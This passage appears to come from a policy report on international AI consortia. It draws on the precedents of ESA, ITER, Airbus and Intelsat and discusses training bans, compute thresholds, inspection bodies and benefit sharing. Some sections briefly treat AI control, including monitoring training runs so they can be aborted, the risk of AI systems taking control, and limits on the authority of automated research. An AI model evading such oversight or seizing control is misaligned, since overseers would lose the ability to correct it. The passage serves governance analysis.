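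None of these measures does much to stop ideas from spreading. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, and a researcher can take a training method home without copying a file. The Centre for Future Generations sees this as a benefit because it wants scientists to bring techniques back to their own institutions. It can encourage that in the lower tier, but in the upper tier the same scientists would have to keep what they learned secret from colleagues at home, even though many would have come from those institutions and expect to return.

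## Sharing costs and work: the record of Airbus, ESA and ITER

A government that pays into a consortium usually wants some of the money to come back to its own companies and laboratories. The European Space Agency (ESA) places contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what that country paid. Members of ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France, contribute mostly finished parts instead of money. Airbus began by giving each national partner a fixed section of the aircraft to build and later became a single company that could, within political limits, decide who built what.

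### ESA's return coefficient

Most of what members pay to ESA is voluntary. About 20% goes to mandatory activities, mainly science, and each country's share of that depends on the size of its economy, according to ESA. The other 80% goes to optional programmes such as rockets and Earth observation, and each government decides how much to contribute to each.

A rule called geographical return governs where ESA spends the money. The agency measures it with a coefficient:

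return coefficient = a country's share of the value of all contracts ÷ its share of all contributions.

Ideally, every country would have a coefficient of 1. Suppose members pay in €1,000 million, of which one country pays €100 million. ESA keeps €100 million for its own staff and sites and places contracts worth €900 million. If the country's firms win €72 million of them, its coefficient is

(72 ÷ 900) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,000) = 0.8.

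To reach a coefficient of 1, the country needs another €18 million of work, which would have to come from firms in other countries. ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest. If €20 million of this country's contracts were routine work counted at half its value, and all other contracts counted in full, the country would have €62 million of a weighted total of €890 million, and its coefficient would be 0.7.

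ESA calculates the coefficient for each programme as well as overall, and a surplus in one can't offset a shortfall in another. Its invitations to tender therefore often specify which countries' firms may bid, and companies choose partners partly by nationality. Auditors check where a firm has its headquarters and research centres, and where it does the work, so that a foreign company can't collect a country's share through a shell subsidiary.

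European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that all members get a return of between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years. These figures can't be the coefficient as ESA defines it, because the average of that coefficient, weighted by contributions, is always exactly 1, so members can't all be below 1. The figures may be guaranteed minimums or ratios of euros received to euros paid.

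### What the rule costs and what it buys

The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi recommended abolishing the rule in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024). He accepts that it persuaded governments to commit large sums and helped member countries to develop space technology, but he considers it outdated, and counterproductive for rockets and telecommunications satellites. He argues that it splits supply chains artificially, duplicates capacity in small markets, sends work to firms that are not the most competitive, and makes it hard for a contractor to replace a supplier that performs badly. He does not estimate the cost of these problems.

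ESA takes about 33 weeks on average to process a contract, compared with 18 at NASA, according to the task force report *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026). Geographical return may explain only part of the difference, but an AI consortium could not accept such a delay, whatever its cause. At the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues use, the cost of a leading training run rises by 74% in 33 weeks.

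Critics often point to Ariane 6, a rocket that ESA's members approved in 2014. According to the French Sénat, it was four years behind schedule when it first flew in July 2024. European Spaceflight's *CNES Boss on Damage Control for ArianeGroup on Ariane 6 Failures* reports that Philippe Baptiste, then the head of the French space agency, blamed the delay and the missed price targets on ESA's complex governance and geographical return. But Baptiste was also defending the manufacturer, and two American rockets of the same generation, Vulcan and New Glenn, first flew at least four years late without a geographical return rule. Ariane 6 has since had a smoother start than either. Ars Technica's *Europe cancels planned upgrades for Ariane 6 rocket* (2026) reports that all eight Ariane 6 missions reached orbit safely, but that high costs make the rocket's future uncertain.

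Geographical return was also in force from the 1980s to the early 2010s, when Arianespace, the company that sells Ariane launches, held up to 60% of the commercial market for launching geostationary satellites. Its competitors then flew expendable rockets whose designs changed slowly. The rule seems to have done much more harm once SpaceX began reusing rockets and Europe needed a new design quickly. Frontier AI changes even faster than rocket technology. But the rule doesn't fully explain Europe's decline, since the American government spends more than five times as much on space as the EU and its member states.

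According to the *Rapport public annuel 2019* (2019) of the Cour des comptes, France's state auditors, the Ariane programme attracts countries because they know their industry will get work in line with what they invest. In 2012 the auditors heard complaints from French agencies and companies about the high cost of using ESA as an intermediary, according to an earlier Cour des comptes report. GRIP (2026), a Belgian research institute, points out that not every member cares equally about having a European rocket. For those that care less, contracts are presumably a large part of the reason to pay.

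ESPI's *The Draghi Report* (2024), a response from the European Space Policy Institute, warns that abolishing the rule could cost ESA some of its members' money. Neither side provides the two numbers that would settle the dispute: how much the rule raises prices, and how much governments would withdraw without it. If it made everything 20% more expensive, each euro would buy

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

of what it could buy under open competition. Abolition would then pay off only if governments cut their contributions by less than 17%, and they are free to cut far more than that, because most of the funding is voluntary. In November 2025, with the rule still in place, they promised ESA a record sum of about €22 billion. Worries about defence probably contributed, so the rule does not deserve all the credit.

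Governments watch their industrial returns. The *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report*, written for the UK Space Agency, lists raising Britain's industrial return among the agency's achievements.

Open competition doesn't prevent political interference either. The EU's space programmes don't use geographical return, yet only one consortium was left bidding to build the EU's IRIS² satellite network. ESPI blames direct pressure from governments and the lack of competition for long delays and a higher price.

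### Choosing the firms before the payers

ESA's members are loosening the rule instead of abolishing it. In December 2024, a review team reaffirmed the principle but recommended more flexible programmes and fewer separate accounts in which returns must balance. Des Dorides and colleagues would go further, moving gradually to a system based on merit. They suggest balancing returns across whole fields of work in the meantime.

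A more radical change, called "fair contribution", reverses the usual order. Companies form the best team they can, ESA chooses a winner, and governments then adjust their payments to match their countries' shares of the work. If a €300 million contract went to a team that did 60% of the work in Germany, 30% in Spain and 10% in Norway, those countries would pay €180 million, €90 million and €30 million. Each country's coefficient would be 1 without any work having been moved.

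But the uncertainty moves to national budgets. Germany might have planned to spend only €100 million, while a country whose firms had lost would have little reason to pay anything. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reports that some industry officials doubted that governments would accept the system.

ESA is testing the idea in a contest for companies that are developing small rockets. As ESA's *European Launcher Challenge* explains, the agency acts as a customer and leaves the design to the companies, which must reach orbit by the end of 2027. They also have to find private money for at least 40% of the cost of demonstrating a later upgrade. ESA set aside more than €900 million. ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026) gives the terms of the first three awards:

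| Company | Contract | Main funder | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace (Germany) | €197.8 million | Germany | Austria, Norway |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg (Germany) | €186.9 million | Germany | Britain |
| PLD Space (Spain) | €158.9 million | Spain | Germany |

In each case, the company's home government pays most of the cost. ESA wants several competing rockets, so this division suits its purpose. An AI consortium that copied the system might end up with each government subsidizing its own AI companies, none of which is large enough to train a frontier model.

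The process was still slow under the relaxed rule. ESA announced the challenge in November 2023 and signed the first contracts 33 months later. By then, one of the five shortlisted companies had gone into administration.

### ITER's payments in parts

ITER's members are building a reactor to show that fusion can produce much more heat than it takes to warm the fuel. The EU bears 45.5% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States bear 9.1% each. Members make about 90% of their contributions in kind, supplying parts or services instead of money. Each member has an agency that orders parts from its own industry and ships them to France, where the central organisation assembles them.

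ITER's members agreed beforehand how much credit each part would earn. If a part with a credit of 100 costs 150 to make, the member that promised it pays the extra 50. This gives members a reason to control their own costs, but not the cost of the whole machine. If a change to a magnet would cost its maker 10 and save 30 during assembly, the project should make the change, but the maker's government would lose money by agreeing to it. In 2015, after a highly critical management review, the members gave the director-general more authority and set up a common reserve fund to pay for such changes.

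Members also wanted their industries to learn how to build a whole reactor, so they divided even single systems. Six of the seven members supplied superconducting cable for the largest set of magnets, and Europe and Japan made the magnets. South Korea and Europe are making the nine sections of the steel vessel that will contain the hot gas. In November 2022, the organisation announced that the edges of some sections differed too much from the design to be welded together, and that cooling pipes on the surrounding heat shields had cracked. It had to remove a section that was already in place.

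In 2006, ITER's members expected that by 2016 they would produce the first plasma, the very hot gas in which fusion occurs. Later schedules moved the date to 2019 and then to December 2025. In 2024, the organisation proposed replacing that brief first test with a research programme on a more complete machine, starting in 2034. Full fusion experiments with deuterium and tritium would begin in 2039, four years later than in the previous schedule. The organisation estimated the additional cost at €5 billion.

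ITER's total cost is hard to establish. The first estimates were around €5 billion, and the organisation's later ones exceed €20 billion. In 2018, the US Department of Energy put the figure at $65 billion, which ITER disputed. Estimates can differ this much because members do most of the spending from their own budgets, at their own prices. The growth is clearer in the EU's accounts, where the estimate for its share of construction had risen from €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion by 2010.

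Letting members contribute parts instead of cash is only one cause of ITER's problems. Nobody had built such a machine before, the pandemic closed factories, and the French nuclear regulator halted part of the assembly in 2022. The arrangement has also held the project together. No member has left since the founding treaty, and Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine. A country that pays one eleventh of the cost can use the technology that all seven members develop.

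### Airbus, from partnership to company

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between a French and a German manufacturer. A Spanish company soon joined, and British Aerospace followed in 1979 with a 20% share. The partners divided the work on each aircraft: Britain made the wings, Germany most of the fuselage, Spain the horizontal tail, and France the cockpit and much of the centre section. They assembled the aircraft in Toulouse, and later also in Hamburg.

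The Airbus partners were both owners and suppliers. Each negotiated a price for its section and kept its costs to itself, so the central organisation did not know exactly what an aircraft cost to build. A partner could make money by overcharging Airbus even if this hurt Airbus overall. But airlines could buy from Boeing or another American manufacturer, which limited how much waste the partners could pass on. Airbus sold few aircraft in its early years and needed government loans to develop new models. The partnership nevertheless lasted three decades and produced the A320, one of the best-selling airliners ever made.

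In 2000, the French, German and Spanish partners merged into a new group, EADS. A year later, Airbus became a single company, in which EADS held 80% and the British partner 20%. Managers could now see the costs of every factory, but they had not yet integrated the factories' operations.

The A380, a double-deck airliner with about 530 kilometres of wiring, exposed this. Engineers in Germany and Spain were using an older version of the design software than their colleagues in France and Britain, and design changes did not transfer reliably between the two versions. When fuselage sections from Hamburg reached Toulouse, many of the cables inside were too short, and workers had to rewire the first aircraft by hand. Deliveries fell about two years behind schedule, and in October 2006 EADS expected the delays to reduce its profits by €4.8 billion over the following four years.

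Investors and customers reacted much faster than ITER's members could. EADS shares lost about a quarter of their value in one day in June 2006, and within weeks the head of Airbus and one of EADS's two chief executives had resigned. FedEx and UPS cancelled their orders for the A380's cargo version. Airbus cut 10,000 jobs and introduced common design tools. The first A380 entered service in October 2007, but airlines came to prefer smaller twin-engine aircraft, and Airbus ended production in 2021 after delivering 251.

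Airbus had less freedom when governments were the customers. In 2003, it was choosing an engine for the A400M, a military transport aircraft for seven European countries. Airbus had a Canadian offer, but European governments wanted a new engine from a European consortium and got their way. That engine contributed to the programme's delays. The first aircraft arrived in 2013, about four years late, after the governments had agreed to provide another €3.5 billion. Becoming a single company made Airbus better at managing its factories, but its customers still asked for local jobs.

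### Intelsat's rule for contracts

Intelsat put price and quality ahead of national shares. Forethought notes that under the interim agreements, members could expect contracts in proportion to their investment only if their firms were competitive on both. If a French and an American company offered equally good equipment for $10 million, the manager could choose the French bid to improve the balance of contracts among members. If the French company charged $11 million instead, the contract went to the American company, whereas ESA might accept the more expensive bid to give France its share.

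American companies won the main contracts for the first generations of satellites, although foreign firms got some work as subcontractors. The permanent treaty of 1971 dropped proportional shares. It required contracts to go to the bid with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, and in a tie it favoured the bid that would do most to encourage worldwide competition.

This worked for Intelsat partly because most of its members had joined to get telephone circuits. A country without a space industry lost nothing when American firms built the satellites. The same rule would suit governments that mainly want access to a frontier model, but those that want to build up their own AI industry would probably demand more.

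### What an AI consortium could divide

These cases can't show which system would work best for AI. ITER is a single experiment with no customers, ESA runs dozens of programmes, and Airbus sells a product. Their results also depended on budgets, competitors and the difficulty of the engineering. Europe's rockets offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In the 1960s, Britain, France and Germany each built one stage of the Europa rocket with little central control, and it never put a satellite into orbit. Its successor, Ariane, also spread work among many countries, but the French space agency controlled the whole design, and the rocket succeeded. Dividing the work may therefore do less damage than dividing authority over how the pieces fit together.

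Data centres would be the easiest part of an AI project to share out. The host country's firms would do much of the construction and supply the electricity. But the chips, the most expensive items, would come mainly from American companies, even if the United States were not a member. Suppose a consortium without the United States spent €10 billion a year, including €6 billion on American chips. A country that paid 10% of the budget, or €1 billion, would get only €400 million of work if the remaining contracts were divided in proportion to contributions. Its coefficient would still be a perfect 1, because ESA's formula counts only contracts in member states.

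In MacAskill's plan, the problem would affect the United States instead. It would host only half of the computing power but, before any later members joined, would have paid 77.6% of the capital. Applying ESA's formula to hosting gives

50 ÷ 77.6 ≈ 0.64

for the United States and about 2.2 for its allies. American chipmakers would recover much of the difference, but Congress might still object to paying for data centres abroad.

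Members could also contribute computing time, and Abecassis and colleagues suggest accepting computing infrastructure, data and talent alongside money. Accepting computing time would be less risky than ITER's system because chip-hours are fairly standard. If one country's machines were late, the consortium could rent others, whereas ITER couldn't buy a spare section of its vessel. The contract would have to make the late country pay the rent. It should also state each pledge in money at current prices. If the price of computing halved every two years, a pledge of a fixed amount of computing would lose three quarters of its value in four years.

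Collecting and labelling data is also easy to divide among countries. A national team would know its country's languages, laws and medical records better than a central team, and workers in different places can label examples independently. But one team would have to set the format and quality standards before the work began, or the datasets would not fit together, as happened with the A380's wiring.

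Duplication can be useful in testing. Two national institutes that examine the same model may find different dangers, whereas a second factory for the same rocket part mostly adds cost. But if every institute had to approve a model, the slowest would determine the release date. A common deadline would help, with a rule for what happens if an institute misses it.

One team should be in charge of the training run. Recent experiments with distributed training have shown that the chips can be in several countries, but the choices of data, model design and training method affect each other. Giving France the data, Germany the model design and Italy the post-training would repeat the Europa rocket's division of work by country. A failed run could waste billions of dollars, and the team might discover the mistake only after months of computing.

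This supports the case Abecassis and colleagues make for a few core sites, where they expect concentrated computing power to keep some advantage over distributed machines. They also want the partnership to fund many small, exploratory projects alongside a few large training runs. The small projects could go to universities and companies across the member countries. The failure of one would not hold up the others, so a rule on national shares would do less harm there than in the core team.

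A consortium could therefore pay for its core laboratory in cash, hire staff for it regardless of nationality, and use data centres, data work and exploratory research to balance members' returns over several years. Countries without a core site would probably ask for more of this other work, and the founders would need to agree on a limit. ESA's experience suggests balancing returns across the whole budget rather than within each programme, so that a country strong in testing would not also need a share of chip design.

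Even a good formula would not show the members whether they were getting value for money. Airbus found out when airlines cancelled orders, but ITER's members have no similar way to tell. If a consortium sold access to its models in competition with private companies, its customers could leave when the models were poor or too expensive. Members that used the models only because their governments had paid for them would have less influence. A consortium with no competitors would not have to worry about losing customers.

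## Making the consortium the only builder of frontier AI

Customers can leave a consortium only if somebody else is allowed to build a comparable model. MAGIC would make it illegal for anyone else to build one, anywhere in the world. *A Narrow Path* would put strict national limits on advanced AI before opening an international laboratory, and Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would require its members to ask permission for very large training runs.

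### How each ban would work

Hausenloy and colleagues want advanced AI systems monitored from the start of training, rather than audited afterwards, by someone who can abort the run, because they fear a system could improve quickly during training. They propose a single institution, MAGIC, and a ban on all other training runs above a fixed size, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring because these companies already record how much computing their customers use. But Google, Meta and xAI train models on their own machines, so the rule would rely on them to police themselves unless inspectors checked. In the longer term, members would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke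 the rules.

MAGIC's scientists would work in one of the most secure buildings in the world, cut off from the internet and perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would face prison for revealing secrets and could not do similar work after leaving. The institution would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that it could prove they were safe. It would build nothing stronger until it had that proof. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could still develop specialised AI, for instance to read medical scans or detect fraud.

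Andrea Miotti co-wrote both MAGIC and *A Narrow Path*, which starts with national law. In its first phase, countries would introduce licences tied to compute thresholds, ban dangerous abilities such as self-improvement, and require developers to justify the safety of their systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes these measures as defence in depth. The joint laboratory, GUARD, would open only in the second phase.

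The ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems drew objections as soon as the plan appeared. One reader thought it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The authors replied that it covered only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software written by people. Another reader pointed out that found systems include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

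Forethought's draft treaty is far more permissive. Members could train any model below 10^27 FLOP. Above that, they would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the new model could not "meaningfully automate AI R&D". A huge weather model would presumably pass, but a general-purpose model that wrote good software probably would not, because much of AI research is writing software and running experiments. If the project applied the test strictly, it would close the most valuable part of the market to everyone else.

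The test would also be hard to run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes the evaluation of AI models as an immature science. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The review also cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability probably lacks it, whereas one that passes may still be harmless in practice. This slightly supports Forethought's rule, which requires a failure, because failure is the more informative result if the testers have tried hard to bring the ability out.

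### The limits in chips

The treaty proposals set their limits at very different levels. Scholefield and colleagues collected several of them, including the one in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and two from a treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*. If H100 chips work at 40% of their peak, the limits correspond to these amounts of hardware:

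| Limit in FLOP | What it would do | H100s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Restrictions begin (Miotti and Wasil) | 1 for 29 days |
| 10^23 | Only a joint laboratory may train (Bilge) | 100 for 29 days |
| 10^24 | Only MAGIC may train (Hausenloy and colleagues) | 1,000 for 29 days |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Nobody may train (Bilge) | 25,000 for 29 days |
| 10^27 | Members need approval (Forethought) | 100,000 for 290 days |

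GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have exceeded the lowest limit. GPT-4 used about twenty times as much compute as MAGIC's limit would allow, and the companies that sell such models would have to stop training their successors. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and was above every known training run until at least mid-2025.

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models, with the latest entries dating from mid-2025. The largest with a compute estimate is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a little under half of Forethought's limit. Eight models have no estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

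For late 2026 there is only a projection. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the compute in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3, that gives

4.6 × 10^26 × 4.6^1.8 ≈ 7 × 10^27

by December 2026, seven times the limit. At this rate, each tenfold increase in size takes about 18 months, so the number of models above 10^27 at the end of 2026 should be close to the number above 10^26 in mid-2025. The list has two of those with estimates, and Epoch AI expected about ten by the start of 2026. Somewhere between two and ten models have therefore probably passed Forethought's limit, if the trend held.

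An enforcement agency's inspectors would need records from the data centres, because they could not rely on estimates of training compute inferred from a model's test scores. When Epoch AI made such estimates, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a run estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP might have exceeded 10^27.

### Why the limit would not stay put

How fast a fixed limit weakens depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, which is close to past estimates for language models. The next table follows a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today, at a rental price of €2 per chip-hour and with no improvement in the chips themselves:

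| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s for 290 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 100,000 | €1.4 billion |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 12,500 | €170 million |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1,600 | €22 million |
| 6 | 2 × 10^24 | 200 | €2.7 million |

After six years, a university department could afford the run. To keep covering the same model, the consortium would have to lower its limit by a factor of about 500, almost to the level Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023.

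There would also be pressure to raise the compute threshold. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and warned that regulators would have to handle them all or raise the threshold. If models reach 10^27 FLOP 18 months after 10^26, about 30 would be above 10^27 by the middle of 2028. An approvals office that fell behind might well prefer a higher threshold, even as the need for a lower one grew.

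Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, think it may need revision every couple of months. Forethought's draft lets the project change the threshold, which in practice gives the decision to the United States. The draft also doesn't specify whether post-training counts. If post-training doesn't count, a company could stop pre-training just below 10^27 and do the rest of the training afterwards.

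Lower limits would eventually cover computers that inspectors cannot track. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* therefore considers banning some research into better algorithms and pausing the production of new AI chips. A ban on algorithm research would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and would be much harder to enforce than a ban on giant data centres, which affects perhaps a few dozen organisations.

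### The case for one builder

Competing developers have a reason to cut corners, because whoever pauses to study a danger may lose to someone who doesn't. Miotti and Wasil argue in *Taking control* (2023) that MAGIC could investigate how to control very powerful systems without this pressure, since nobody else could legally build them. Forethought wants at least a temporary monopoly for the same reason, and expects that short pauses, perhaps a few months each, could make a great difference during an intelligence explosion. A sole developer could also work first on applications with less military value and refuse to build the most dangerous ones.

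The weights would also be easier to protect. If five companies hold comparable models, a thief has to break into only the one with the weakest security.

Forethought would accept a monopoly in practice rather than in law. Its project would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that others could not keep up. If outsiders' runs grow at the rate Epoch AI estimates, they would need about nine months to make up a threefold difference and 18 months to make up a tenfold one. The project could spend that time on safety. But the larger runs would also bring dangerous abilities sooner, and outsiders might respond by spending more. MacAskill would gladly accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over when to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues would not need to make this trade, because their consortium relies on the ban and has no mandate to hurry.

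All these benefits depend on which countries stay outside the consortium. Scher and colleagues, who developed their plan for a halt at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to address this in the first article of their agreement. Signatories need not enforce the ban on other countries themselves, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. MIRI argues that a ban can work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

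This is more convincing for MIRI's coalition, which the United States and China would lead together, than for a Western project like Forethought's. China could have completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months with the chips it had in October 2025. If China refused to observe the limit, Forethought's project would have a monopoly only among its own members and could pause only for as long as its lead over China lasted.

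### The case against centralising

A private developer faces restraint from rival companies and from customers who can go elsewhere. Under a monopoly, almost all the restraint has to come from the project's own rules and members. The two-thirds votes and divided keys in Forethought's plan are meant to provide that restraint, but a mistake in those rules would matter far more than in a consortium with competitors. If a majority of the members wanted to misuse the technology, nobody outside would have comparable technology to resist them with.

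*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes limits on how far a centralized project may use AI to speed up its own research. The project's board would set red lines on the authority of automated systems, and oversight would have to increase as the research accelerated. These limits are useful because a few insiders with a secret lead in automated research might soon be able to work without the rest of the organisation. They rely on the board understanding what the researchers are doing.

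*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a more drastic remedy, which builds on earlier plans for central control. An international organisation would control computing resources, but every participating country would keep the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI work anywhere, including inside the organisation itself. No small group could then take over quietly. But a government with a grievance about money or contracts could threaten to stop the whole project, and such threats would become more frequent as more countries joined.

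Supporters of a monopoly mostly admit that it would slow progress. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised group. They would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure. They also think publishing safety research can be dangerous. A method that made small models as capable as large ones might reduce the need for large, opaque systems, but somebody could apply it to the largest models and make them more dangerous. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists in member states, and those scientists could not easily check its work.

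Some of this slowness is deliberate. People who expect uncontrolled AI to cause human extinction consider a delay of a few years a small sacrifice. Those who think the danger is small or distant find a monopoly much less attractive, because the delay would also mean later medical treatments and higher prices.

The order of events matters as well. Joint projects can run many years late, as ITER has. If an AI consortium banned its members' other training runs on the day it was founded and then took two years to train its own first model, the largest runs in non-member countries would have grown by

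4.6² ≈ 21 times

in the meantime, at Epoch AI's rate. Hausenloy and colleagues could live with such a delay if their ban covered the whole world, because they would rather have no frontier AI than the unsafe kind. A Western project that wants to stay ahead could not.

Forethought's draft reduces this risk by having the consortium hire existing companies, which would already have staff, machines and a working model. But it does not say when members must stop training. Belfield's sequence is safer on this point, since the partners would complete a pilot and a larger second project before absorbing the remaining projects. A treaty could copy this by delaying the ban until the consortium had trained a model as good as the best one outside. The companies would keep racing until then, and would have a strong incentive to train as much as they could before the ban began.

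### Forethought's doubts about its own plan

Forethought's note compares an international project with three alternatives and lists its possible disadvantages. Compared with regulated private companies, it could concentrate power, invite abuse and reduce innovation. Compared with an American government project, it would be more bureaucratic and might fall behind competitors or make mistakes that lead to AI systems taking control. Compared with a United Nations project, it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict.

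MacAskill still tentatively prefers it to all three, mainly because he thinks a UN project is infeasible and fears an American dictatorship more than slow decisions by committee. He hesitates mainly because such a form of government would be unusual, and because he worries about the quality of its decisions and the concentration of power.

The last of these is a serious problem for this plan. MacAskill thinks most of the gains would come from achieving a monopoly while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly clauses take effect as soon as members stop training, but the protection against dictatorship depends on the founder rule, shutdown switches that Washington may refuse, and encryption that doesn't protect a model in use. If negotiators kept the training ban and weakened the rest to win American consent, the allies would have helped remove the private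 competitors that now limit any one organisation's power and got little in return.

### A joint laboratory or an inspectorate

One of the drafters of the 2025 call for red lines thinks that a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. One version, a pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies, would make AI safer but is unrealistic, partly because the companies' heads would never agree to it. Governments might instead fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up, but it would stay two or three generations behind and would not slow the leaders down. A centre for safety research would not help much either, because the main gaps are in enforcement and political will rather than research.

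On this view, governments should first agree on red lines, meaning things no AI developer may do. They should then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a similar scheme that also needs no joint laboratory, but they would keep a compute threshold. Above that threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

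The events of 2026 partly support this argument. EFAI, as predicted, has a budget far too small for frontier training and no power over anyone else's models. But the campaign for red lines has done no better, since governments have so far produced only declarations. The nuclear precedent also fits poorly with the idea that rules come before institutions, because the IAEA was eleven years old when states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

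Several plans combine an international agency with a joint AI project. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would create an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a laboratory for joint research, and a council above both to make political decisions. Belfield proposes an international agency alongside the allied project. The agency would develop gradually, starting with the first tests of frontier models, followed by a network of national institutes and agreed safeguards, and then trial inspections of data centres. An agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would accompany the agency.

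The best reply to the critic is that inspectors can enforce a red line but cannot decide who may cross it later. If researchers learn to build more powerful systems safely, some company or country will want to go first. Governments that expect this have a reason to prepare in secret and leave the treaty once ready. A joint laboratory would give them an agreed way to proceed and a share in the results, so they would have less to gain by leaving. This argument supports a joint laboratory only if it is, or would become, the sole builder of frontier AI.

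Even an exclusive laboratory would need inspectors first, because nobody could enforce MAGIC's or Forethought's limit without measuring training runs in other people's data centres. Governments could start taking these measurements before they agreed on who should own a laboratory, where to put it or how to divide the votes.

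## What is offered to states left out

A consortium of nine states would set training limits for countries that had no part in writing them. It could threaten those countries with export controls, but willing compliance would be safer, so under several plans it would offer them something in return, usually called benefit sharing. The British research centre GovAI's report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines this as supporting and accelerating other countries' access to what AI produces. People favour it for reasons of economic development, technological independence or foreign policy. In the consortium plans the motive is mostly foreign policy, because the founders want outsiders to stop building frontier AI.

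The plans offer excluded states some benefits but almost no power. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on why the US government might share, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, although it calls the boundary fuzzy.

### Good standing

To be "in good standing" under the draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and must not have committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it may buy access to the models the project releases and trade in products that AI has developed, and it receives a fraction of the profits. Members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and they promise it a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define.

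The main text of Forethought's note says access would be "cheap", but the draft treaty mentions only the ability to purchase it. A more serious limit is that only members would have the right to buy frontier chips (H100s or better). India could stay in good standing for ten years and still have no right to buy the chips it would need to run a large model at home. It would have to use AI remotely, on the project's terms, which is the kind of dependence Abecassis and colleagues warn against.

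Countries that are not in good standing would lose all these benefits, and members would stop AI-related trade with them. Today the embargo would mainly cover chips, software and cloud services, but it could cover almost everything if AI later designed most medicines and ran most factories. These countries would also lose the promise about their sovereignty, which would give any government that could still build its own AI a strong reason to do so.

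The embargo would hardly work inside Europe. If France trained a large model without permission, Germany could not close its border to French AI products without breaking EU single market rules.

Rulings on a country's standing are major decisions, so any four allies could block such a ruling under the founder rule. The draft does not specify a country's standing before the first vote. Four allies could protect a country from an American accusation if countries began in good standing, or keep it out if countries had to apply for that standing.

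The United States has already tried ranking other countries. In its final days, President Biden's administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights. The rule split the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes faced the tightest, and all others fell in between. All eight allies in MacAskill's plan were in the top group. President Trump's administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. A treaty would be harder to drop, though only slightly if one member could amend it.

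### What the equity comes to

The note sets aside 10% of the equity for states in good standing. Half would go to countries equally and half in proportion to population. The United Nations has 193 members, so if all of them except the nine founders qualified and none bought its way in, there would be 184 recipients with about 7.45 billion people. The equal part would be

5% ÷ 184 ≈ 0.027%

for each country. India, with some 1.46 billion people, would also get

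5% × 1.46 ÷ 7.45 ≈ 0.98%.

The last two columns assume that the project distributes $1 trillion in profit in one year, a round number far above what any company has earned.

| Country | Population | Equal part | Population part | Total | Payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 0.93 million | 0.027% | 0.0006% | 0.028% | $280 million | $300 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 0.027% | 0.98% | 1.01% | $10.1 billion | $7 |
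| China | 1.41 billion | 0.027% | 0.95% | 0.97% | $9.7 billion | $7 |

The payment would equal about 5% of Fiji's annual output but only about 0.25% of India's. The whole 10% would come to $100 billion, roughly half of what rich countries gave in development aid in 2024.

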